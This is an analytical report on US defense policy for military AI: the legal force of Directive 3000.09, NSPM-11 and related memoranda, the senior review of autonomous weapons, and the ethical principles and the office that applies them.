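# US defense policy on transparency and accountability for military AI

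## The documents, their legal force and who can see what

The United States Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, uses artificial intelligence (AI) in drones and other weapons, in software that helps staff choose targets, and in office work. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. No single law governs all of these uses. The rules come from several documents with differing legal force: a directive on autonomous weapons (those that can choose and attack targets with no more input from a person after someone activates them), a set of ethical principles, a plan for applying them, presidential memoranda, and provisions of the annual defense law. Most of these texts are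 public, but the government does not release most of the decisions officials make under them.

### Who can issue, change and waive what

A statute outranks the other documents and binds both the president and the secretary of defense. Only Congress can repeal it, and officials can waive it only where its text allows. Congress usually legislates on defense through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a yearly law that sets defense policy and reporting duties. The fiscal 2026 act has a section headed "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09", listed in AGORA, a public database of AI rules, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*. The section leaves DoD in control of the weapons directive but requires the department to notify Congress when it waives part of it.

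A president can issue a memorandum without a vote in Congress. The heads of executive agencies must carry it out within existing law and the funding Congress has provided. It affects private companies only indirectly, through their contracts with those agencies. A president can grant exceptions or write waiver powers into the text, and a successor can revoke the memorandum with a signature. The 2024 and 2026 memoranda on AI in national security both end with a clause stating that they create no right enforceable in court, so someone harmed by a breach cannot sue on the memorandum itself.

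The secretary or deputy secretary of defense issues DoD directives, which bind the military services, the combatant commands and the defense agencies, but not agencies outside the department, such as the CIA. The department can rewrite a directive without asking Congress, as it did in January 2023 with Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news item, attributes the update to new technology, a reorganized department and a changed security environment. The directive requires three top officials to approve certain autonomous weapons in a senior review, which the deputy secretary can waive in cases of urgent military need.

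A secretary's memo also binds the department and is much quicker to write. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used one in January 2026 to order that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, a policy that Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes. Officials below the secretary write memos too, and the public may learn of these only through the press. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a one-page memo, dated November 30, 2026, that the trade news site DefenseScoop obtained. In it, two officials who answer directly to Hegseth set dates for building a new four-star headquarters for drones and robots, including January 7, 2027, for a nominee for commander. A memo cannot authorize a new combatant command, which requires a statute. The two officials wrote that if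 legislation does not come, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". How much they could do that way is a legal question, but the sentence shows how much officials think they can do without Congress.

A strategy has the least force. It sets aims and assigns tasks, but an office that misses a milestone breaks no rule unless a directive or memo made the milestone mandatory.

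| Document | Date | Issuer | Force | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems" | November 2012, reissued January 2023 | Deputy secretary of defense | Binds all of DoD | Yes |
| AI Ethical Principles | February 2020 | Secretary of defense, by memo | DoD policy | Yes |
| Responsible AI Pathway | June 2022 | Deputy secretary of defense | Plan with tasks for DoD offices | Yes |
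| National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and its framework | October 2024 | President Biden; White House | Bound national security agencies until June 2026 | Yes, except a classified annex |
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA, Section 1061 | December 2025 | Congress | Statute | Yes |
| NSPM-11 | June 5, 2026 | President Trump | Binds national security agencies | Yes, except a classified annex it orders |

### Four audiences, and the difference between answering and disclosing

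Four groups need different information about military AI, so a system can be transparent to one of them without being transparent to the others. Operators and commanders act on a system's output, so they need to know what it can do, where it tends to fail and what it is doing right now. Reviewers and testers inside DoD need design records and test data to decide whether to approve a system. Congress and its auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) want to know whether the department follows its own rules and how often it waives them, and they can read classified material if they have the right clearances. The public, including reporters, researchers and people who live where the weapons are used, sees only what DoD releases or somebody leaks.

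Accountability is separate from disclosure. An official is accountable for a decision if someone else, such as a superior officer, an inspector general, a court-martial or a congressional committee, can demand reasons for it and impose consequences. Disclosure means that outsiders learn of the decision and the reasons for it. A commander might lose a post over a bad strike without the public learning which software was involved, and DoD might publish a long test report that doesn't show who approved the system. But accountability partly depends on disclosure, because Congress cannot question a decision it doesn't know about, and DoD alone decides whether an error has consequences if nobody outside the department knows of it.

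Classification accounts for much of the difference in who can see these documents. Authorized officials mark information confidential, secret or top secret according to how much damage its release could do to national security, and readers must have both a clearance and a need to know. Law or policy also limits who may have a further category, controlled unclassified information. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees both systems, issued a notice on how agencies should handle each kind of information when they use AI tools (ISOO 2026). Material outside both categories can also stay unpublished. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts properly classified material and much internal deliberation.

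In a memo launching a pilot program to manage classification with AI, DoD blamed outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction" and described them as a danger to its mission, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

A public rule can govern secret decisions. Directive 3000.09, for example, names the officials who must approve a weapon and the questions they must answer. Their answers draw on test results, an enemy's defenses and the weapon's own weak points, and officials can classify all of these, along with the approval itself. An outsider then knows what the review covers but not which weapons were reviewed or approved. Some months after the directive was reissued in 2023, reporters asked about reviews of specific weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson replied, "We cannot comment on the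 DOD Directive 3000.09 review process" for any particular system, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). If a rule has a classified annex, part of the rule is secret too.

### The 2026 memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that now takes precedence over DoD's AI policies. It covers the "national security enterprise": DoD, the intelligence agencies, and other agencies that use national security systems (the computer systems behind intelligence, military command and weapons). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four pillars. Under "adoption", agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and get the most advanced commercial models to their staff without delay. Under "adaptation", they must start from commercial or open-source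 technology and build their own where security or the mission rules that out. "Assurance" requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, as supported by testing. "Accountability" forbids the use of AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for observing those limits.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed". This standard is broad because it sets no deadline for correction and does not say who must monitor the system. An operator who can abort an attack in progress meets it, but arguably so does a unit that studies a bad strike afterwards and has the software changed. The memorandum does not itself require a human to approve each use of force; for weapons, it relies on Directive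 3000.09. The definition also does not require anyone outside the unit to see the monitoring records, and the word "transparency" does not appear in the memorandum.

The memorandum bases accountability entirely on the chain of command, which it defines as the designated succession of people who exercise authority, direction and control toward a lawful objective. Commanders, directors and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" at every level. The obligations listed just before that phrase cover speech, bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, but not targeting errors, for which commanders already answer under military law. This arrangement makes clear who must answer and gives commanders no room to blame the software. However, they answer to their superiors and ultimately to the president, and the memorandum adds no new duty to report to Congress or the public.

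The memorandum weakens AI companies as a possible outside check on the military. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days. These clauses stem from a dispute in early 2026. According to Arms Control Today, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic after it rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. One can fairly argue that a vendor should not hold a veto over military operations,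 since nobody elected it. But public authorities must then set the limits, which makes the rules still to be written more important.

Trump gave officials 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to produce three of the documents. Hegseth was to update Directive 3000.09 and review it every year. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for those systems, and the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) were to jointly issue a policy on the governance of AI in national security systems, with "implementation and reporting requirements". The third document was a classified annex on sensitive matters. Under the memorandum, the governance policy should be as consistent as is appropriate with a civilian model, OMB's memorandum M-25-21. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) explains that M-25-21 requires most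 agencies to inventory their AI uses every year and provide information about the waivers they grant.

By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there seemed to be no public sign of the governance policy, the annex or the revised directive. The annex may have been issued anyway, because the White House can issue a secret document without announcing it. The lack of any public sign of the governance policy matters more, because that policy would contain any new inventory or reporting duty.

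### What the 2024 memorandum had required

NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and its "associated guidance". President Joe Biden signed NSM-25 in October 2024. The memorandum, whose text is in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), named lack of transparency and lack of accountability among the risks agencies had to manage. It required DoD and other departments to write their own AI guidance and to publish it as far as feasible. DoD also had to report to the president on its actions every year for at least five years. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained the detail.

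The framework banned some uses outright and attached conditions to others. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff, and they could not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It then defined a class of "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights or safety. Before such a use, an agency had to

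- write down the purpose, the expected benefit, the possible failure modes and the quality of the data, and drop the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks;
- test it under realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it;
- train its operators in its limits, and give them the results of later monitoring.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year at a time. The officer had to inform the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days of doing so. Each agency also had to send the adviser a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses, with the risks of each and the steps taken to manage them.

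The public was entitled to see less. The secretary of defense had to publish yearly counts of all waivers and of those still active. Departments had to keep public lists of any categories of use they had added to the banned or high-impact ones, and oversight officials had to write an annual report, unclassified as far as practicable. The public would have learned from these documents how often DoD made exceptions, but not for which systems.

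The framework left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, so its high-impact rules did not add a second review for those weapons. Agencies had 180 days to begin the risk practices, which put the start in April 2025, three months into Trump's term. His administration therefore had to apply a scheme that it came to regard as a burden.

### How supporters and critics read the change

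The White House fact sheet called NSM-25 outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors. Rocco, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the new memorandum's order to update military AI policies and its plans to hire technical talent. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, criticized the memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), saying it paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), a more neutral account, described a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

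The Council on Foreign Relations published more detailed assessments by two former officials in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, rejected the description of the memorandum as deregulation. He argued that the government depends on technology it did not build, and that the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards, bringing testing in-house and making assurance a term of the contract. He added that such a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and wanted Congress to write the main elements into law. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, found "more continuity than change" and approved of the emphasis on human responsibility, but doubted that people would trust this White House to carry it out.

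Horowitz is right about the principle. NSM-25 also referred to a responsible human chain of command, and no one in this debate proposes to hold software responsible instead. There is much less continuity in the specific duties. Named officials were responsible for the waiver counts, the inventory of high-impact uses, the public lists and the annual oversight reports, and the public text of NSPM-11 contains no equivalent. The governance policy could restore most of these duties, and its civilian model suggests that it might. Until it appears, the critics have the stronger argument on disclosure, even if the supporters turn out to be right about command.

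## Directive 3000.09 and the review of autonomous weapons

NSPM-11 leaves the rules on autonomy in weapons to Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter first signed in November 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) based a weapon's level of review on its operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected, went through the ordinary process for buying weapons. Three senior officials had to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before troops received it, with exemptions mainly for defense against incoming attacks. The directive did not ban any type of weapon, but it required both kinds to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

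In January 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a longer version. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept the two approvals and the standard of human judgment. It added the AI Ethical Principles and the 2022 plan for applying them, a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs the senior review, and a working group of officials to advise on reviews. A modified weapon now needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, published an annotated copy of the new text, introduced as the first major update of the policy. Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to the trade news site Breaking Defense. That description fits the approval requirements, which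 hardly changed, but some of the smaller edits matter.

### How the senior review works

A military service, Special Operations Command or a defense agency that wants an autonomous weapon must submit it for approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins roughly when engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design, so laboratory work and early prototypes need no approval. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, which includes sending a prototype into real operations but not tests, exercises or experiments.

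| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its training and its doctrine let them do so and obey the law of war |
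| Limits on an attack | The weapon will finish within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or get more input; design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate check |
| Failures and interference | The design minimizes the probability and consequences of failures | Safeguards are in place, and monitoring will catch changes in surroundings, data or use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
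| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate, and controls are understandable and show the system's status |
| AI | Plans ensure consistency with the ethical principles and the 2022 plan | Deployment and use will be consistent with both |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The working group helps the approving officials consider all of DoD's interests. Its members come from the Joint Staff and the offices of the under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief AI officer and the director of operational testing. All must be federal employees or active-duty service members, so no outside experts take part. If the officials refuse approval, the last step in the flow chart is "Do not develop or field the system."

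The directive also requires the technology in a weapon, and the data behind it, to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The glossary does not define "relevant personnel", but the phrase appears in a list of design features beside cybersecurity and operator controls, and it most plausibly covers operators, testers and investigators. This internal transparency is useful because, after a bad strike, an investigator with usable records can work out whether the operator, the sensor or the software was at fault. But the directive does not order anyone to publish a review, its outcome or the reasons for it. Its only provision about the public requires the department's public affairs chief to approve guidance on what to tell people.

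### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which DoD intends them to work autonomously;
- autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, when they defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at equipment;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again firing only at equipment;
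- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles is the typical defensive case, because no operator could approve each shot in time. DoD added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles in 2023. Later that year it launched Replicator, a program to field thousands of drones within two years, as DefenseScoop reported. The exemption may therefore now cover many more situations than it did at first. An autonomous weapon that selects people as its targets fits none of the exemptions and always needs a senior review or a waiver. Exempt weapons must still pass testing and legal review.

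The directive does not name the official who decides that a weapon is exempt or require anyone else to check the decision. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must ensure that DoD's acquisition guidance requires a written record of each such decision, which "should" exist before formal development and again before fielding. The service developing the weapon can ask the working group for advice but need not. The exemption decision seems to be the weakest point of the procedure, because a service that wants a weapon quickly has a reason to read the exemptions generously. If it reads them wrongly, the three senior officials may never hear of the weapon.

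In a case of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the two reviews can ask the deputy secretary to waive the requirement. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy group, counted the waiver among the "significant loopholes" that DoD had carried over from 2012.

The 2012 version allowed the deputy secretary to waive every part of the review except the legal one. The 2023 version drops that exception, but this probably changes little, because the waiver applies only to the senior review and a separate paragraph requires the services to carry out legal reviews. Other paragraphs still require testing, operator training and a design that permits human judgment. A waiver removes the check by senior officials that the services have done all this.

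### A tank formation and a tank model

Whether a weapon needs the senior review often depends on what counts as selecting a target. Suppose a surveillance drone films a column of enemy tanks. A commander selects that column and launches a munition that flies to the area, finds the tanks with its own sensor and hits one. The directive's glossary gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group, so an operator has selected the target even though the munition's software determines which tank to hit. Because DoD intends this munition for semi-autonomous use only, the program proceeds through the flow chart to ordinary acquisition rules, without the senior review.

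If the commander instead sends the munition into a valley to destroy any tank of one model, the weapon is autonomous because no operator has selected the targets. According to the glossary, a type of target, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft", is not a specific target group. The other questions in the flow chart do not exempt the weapon from the senior review, because it is not defending a base, a platform or a drone, its warhead is lethal, and no earlier approval covers it. The sensor and software could be identical in both cases, since the classification depends on DoD's intended use. If DoD intends both uses, the weapon needs the review.

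Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes one product near this line, Anduril's Altius drone. It can carry out a whole mission while an operator only supervises, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. On that account, the drone counts as semi-autonomous because of how its users operate it, and they could change that without building a new drone. However, the directive forbids combatant commanders to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption unless the senior officials approve.

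Just Security, an online law and policy journal, also argues that DoD has not made clear how tightly bounded a target group must be. It infers from the repeated word "particular" in the glossary's examples that a class as broad as "any armored vehicle" might not qualify. The glossary in fact excludes general classes and types of target outright. The criticism is sound, however, for a group that changes after a commander has selected it. In the journal's example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The glossary requires a "discrete group" but does not limit how far apart its members can move or how long a selection remains valid.

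The tanks the commander selected arguably remain selected wherever they go, but only if the drones can tell them from other tanks. If the software recognizes only the model, the swarm is attacking any tank of that model in the area. That makes it autonomous under the glossary, even if it is confined to a smaller area.

As a partial safeguard, the directive requires a weapon to stop or get further input from an operator if it cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. But the commander may have set wide limits, and jamming may have cut the link to the operator. The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that the weapons would not select new targets when communications failed. The 2023 version omits this explicit instruction. Part of the old rule survives in the definitions, because a weapon that DoD intended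 to select new targets after losing communications would count as autonomous and need the review. If a swarm loses its link and then violates the law of war, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

### Human judgment and the "loop"

The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it covers, exempt or not, to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not define the phrase. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who studies an area, concludes that only enemy armor is there and releases an autonomous munition to operate there for half an hour could satisfy this standard without seeing the tank it destroys.

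The US government has defended the flexibility of the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context, and that the right level can differ even between functions of one weapon. The argument has considerable merit, because a crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, while planners may have days to consider a strike on a building. A rule strict enough for the planners would prevent the crew from defending itself.

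Arms Control Today and Just Security both object that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no clear or agreed definition. Vague standards such as "reasonable care" are common in law, but courts publish decisions that show over time what those standards mean. DoD does not release the outcomes of its senior reviews, which are the nearest equivalent. Officials who take part in the reviews may have a good idea of what is appropriate for a given weapon, but outsiders cannot tell whether DoD has ever found that a weapon left too little room for human judgment.

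DoD statements have added to the confusion about Directive 3000.09. In June 2026, an official said in a statement to NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" whenever forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such rule and does not use the word "loop". It sets out how to get approval for weapons that select targets without an operator. The Congressional Research Service uses "in the loop" to describe semi-autonomous weapons and "out of the loop" to describe autonomous ones, and US policy prohibits neither.

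The official's statement is wrong as a description of the directive. The official may have meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon, which is compatible with the directive, or that US forces have never in practice used a weapon whose targets no operator had selected. The second claim would be important news, but the statement is too vague to establish it.

At least one officer had already misread the directive in the same way, as stricter than it is. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an army colonel who was developing defenses against drones under the 2012 version. The colonel believed the policy prohibited a use of autonomy that it allowed and exempted from the senior review.

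### What DoD has disclosed about reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive's first version took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense, which had obtained the statement, later pointed out that it could mean either that no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need a review or that DoD had granted waivers. The first explanation would mean that the military was still some way from building such weapons, or that the services had fitted theirs within the exemptions. The second would mean that DoD had waived its main safeguard every time it applied.

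After the 2023 revision, DoD stopped releasing even this much information. DefenseScoop reported that the spokesperson refused to discuss particular systems. It also reported that a senior DoD expert on autonomy said at a conference in August 2023, "We have started that [3000.09] process," but could not go into detail because the matter was "not unclassified". This remark is the clearest public sign that DoD has used the revised procedure, though it does not show how many weapons officials have considered or what they decided. When DefenseScoop asked whether silence on the reviews was official policy, the spokesperson had nothing to add and gave no reason for the silence.

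Little seems to have been disclosed since. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them. In July 2026, Just Security wrote that it knew of no report that US forces had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and of no direct DoD statement that they had not. It said Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, might eventually produce such a weapon.

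DoD has a good case for keeping the review of a particular weapon secret, because an enemy could use the file to work out how to defeat the weapon. It has a much weaker case for withholding yearly totals of reviews, refusals and waivers, which would be of little use to an enemy. DoD has disclosed a total before, when it said in 2019 that the number of required reviews was zero.

### The update due in September 2026

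The revision that Trump ordered in June 2026 could settle some of these questions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the yearly reviews due to follow it give the directive its first fixed revision cycle. DoD does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Vincent mentions none in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), which covers Hegseth's September 30 speech announcing the new drone headquarters, or in a December 2 report on the memo about the headquarters' deadlines, though either report might have done so.

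An update could still exist, since DoD could have restricted its distribution. But the department briefed reporters on the 2023 version and cleared it for public release, so a new public version would probably have been noticed. The 2023 text is therefore still the best guide to the rules in force, and nobody outside the government can say what DoD has changed or plans to change.

A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of rewriting the directive in 90 days. Gallego (2026) feared that the rewrite might shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. He also warned that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or civilians so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to US forces. He asked what would prevent friendly fire, whether DoD briefs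 allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on drones, has its own staff for preventing civilian harm. He requested answers by June 26 and had received none when NOTUS reported on the letter the following week.

Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it fields, and that his team had drafted the 2023 version so that it could adapt to new technology. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid a weapon that might hit their own troops, but those reasons protect civilians less well. They also do not help with a scattered tank formation, where the weapon may work exactly as designed and the dispute is over whether anyone selected the target. Just Security recommends that the revision spell out the limits of a target group, and CSIS recommends that the definition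 of an autonomous weapon include the software that directs weapons.

Hegseth wants the planned Autonomous Warfare Command to have "service-like authorities" and to both buy and operate weapons, and he aims to establish it by October 1, 2027. The current directive, issued in 2023, requires the military services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies to submit weapons for senior review, while the duties of other combatant commanders mainly concern the use of weapons. If the new command develops its own weapons, they will still need approval, but the directive does not assign anyone there to request it.

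## The ethical principles, the 2022 plan and the office meant to apply them

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. A set of five ethical principles is the main public standard for the rest of DoD's AI, including software that helps staff find and rank targets. The directive also applies them to AI inside weapons. The principles are much vaguer than the directive's own rules, and DoD relied on a plan and a new office to turn them into requirements that engineers could test.

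### Five principles

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, an outside panel of technology executives and academics that advises the secretary of defense, proposed the principles under the same five names that DoD uses today. The *DIB AI Principles supporting document* justifies adopting ethical principles on the grounds that the board expected AI to transform the character of war and thought a competitive advantage in it essential to national security, so the board did not see ethics as an obstacle to military AI.

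Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles in a memo of February 21, 2020. In the wording that the Department of Defense later copied into Directive 3000.09, they amount to this:

- **Responsible:** staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- **Equitable:** DoD takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** relevant staff understand the technology and how colleagues build and use it, with methods, data sources and documentation that they can audit.
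- **Reliable:** each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
- **Governable:** DoD can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior.

Esper's version differs from the board's in a few places. The board wanted "technical experts" to understand the systems, and DoD changed this to "relevant personnel", which can include commanders and operators. The board also wanted people and automatic mechanisms to be able to shut a system down, and cited escalatory behavior as a reason to do so. DoD kept the ability to shut systems down but didn't specify who or what should do it, or mention escalation.

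### What "traceable" and "governable" would take

Neither principle specifies a record, a test or a control. The table shows what each phrase would plausibly need in practice.

| Principle | Phrase | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | "appropriate understanding of the technology" | Training for each role, and a plain account of where the system tends to fail |
| Traceable | "development processes" | A history of versions, training data, test results and approvals |
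| Traceable | "operational methods" | Written procedures for what staff must check before they act on an output |
| Traceable | "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources" | A record of where each piece of data came from, how old it is and who last verified it |
| Governable | "fulfill their intended functions" | A written statement of the function, and tests against it |
| Governable | "detect and avoid unintended consequences" | Monitoring after fielding, with a threshold at which somebody must act |
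| Governable | "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | A working off switch, a person with authority to use it, and a way to carry on without the system |

DoD does not define "relevant personnel" here or in the directive's rule on weapon design. The first principle refers to "DoD personnel", so "relevant personnel" probably gives no rights to Congress, the vendor's management or people injured in a strike.

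It is also unclear whether "traceable" requires a log of each use. When DoD adopted the principles, an Associated Press story published by Fortune as *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) said that decisions made by automated systems should be traceable. The principle's text is narrower, covering methods, data sources and design documents, so a program could arguably comply by fully documenting how engineers built the software without recording what it displayed during each use. The broader reading makes more sense, because nobody can audit "operational methods" without evidence of what operators did, but the wording does not require it.

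The "governable" principle raises a different problem. Minutes after launching a missile, operators may no longer be able to recall it. Software that lists targets is easy to switch off, but a headquarters that depends on it for hundreds of targets a day may have too few analysts left to do the work by hand. Switching it off then helps only if the unit has kept and practiced a slower method.

### The 2022 plan

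Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the Responsible AI Pathway in June 2022. It has six tenets:

- governance, meaning structures for continuous oversight of how DoD uses AI;
- warfighter trust, so that operators know how far to rely on a system;
- the product and acquisition lifecycle, with attention to risk from the start of a project;
- requirements validation, so that officials consider the risks of AI when they decide what a new system must do;
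- a responsible AI ecosystem, which means work with allies, companies and universities;
- the workforce.

Each tenet has a goal and several tasks, called lines of effort. The CDAO led many of these tasks, and under secretaries and other officials led the rest. Under the warfighter trust tenet, DoD planned a testing framework that would combine real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence, and user feedback. Under the acquisition tenet, it planned standard contract language that would let the government test a vendor's AI independently, monitor its performance, obtain documentation, and demand a remedy if it could not use the product in line with the ethical principles.

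The clearest product is the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the CDAO put online in November 2023. It guides a project team through an assessment called SHIELD, from identifying the relevant risks to monitoring the system in service, and points to more than 70 tools that can help. One of SHIELD's six steps is "log for traceability". Use of the toolkit is voluntary and teams do not have to publish their assessments, so outsiders cannot tell how many programs follow the method. DoD also does not appear to have published which lines of effort its offices finished.

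### The office and its moves

The CDAO grew out of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which DoD set up in June 2018 under its chief information officer to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. In December 2021 Hicks ordered a successor that would report directly to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes both steps. The new office absorbed the center, the chief data officer's staff and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon’s New Lead Data And AI Office Reaches Full Operational Capability*. DefenseScoop reports that it also absorbed Advana, a data platform, and Maven, which applies AI to intelligence and targeting.

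Directive 3000.09 requires the CDAO to monitor and evaluate AI in weapons, advise the secretary on it, and issue guidance on how to test it. The office must also work with the under secretary for research and engineering on "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles and the Pathway. This last duty is the most important for accountability, because testers cannot fail a system for breaching a principle until someone has defined what counts as a breach.

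On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under that same under secretary. The Congressional Research Service called this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the move would lead the force to think AI "isn't a priority". A defense official told DefenseScoop that the move would add no layers of review and that the office would keep performing its statutory duties. Both comments concern how fast DoD adopts AI. For oversight, losing direct access to the deputy secretary probably matters more, because he can settle disputes between a cautious tester and a service that wants to move quickly.

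The CDAO also lost staff and changed leaders. Vincent reported on departures in spring 2025, when DoD was offering employees deferred resignation. An official trying to rebuild the staff said, according to Vincent (2025), that "a lot of the good talent left" because the office was not producing usable capability. In December the CDAO's chief, Douglas Matty, left to work on the Golden Dome missile defense project. Cameron Stanley, who had once run Project Maven and came from Amazon Web Services, replaced him.

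On November 13, 2026, DoD renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after the president ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Existing programs will continue under the new name, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The announcement mentions no change in the chain of command. The CDAO's timeline, which predates the renaming, places the office under research and engineering.

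It is harder to establish who does the responsible-AI work now. In 2022 the office had a chief of responsible AI, Diane Staheli. The CDAO's *Leadership* page from 2026, before the renaming, lists deputies for warfighting, intelligence, enterprise systems and policy, but no chief of responsible AI. The policy deputy's biography describes a team "focused on driving" adoption. Another biography mentions a division for AI assessment and assurance, which developed methods for testing and continuous monitoring, but its former head had moved to run enterprise systems. Some of the responsible-AI work may continue in that division under another name.

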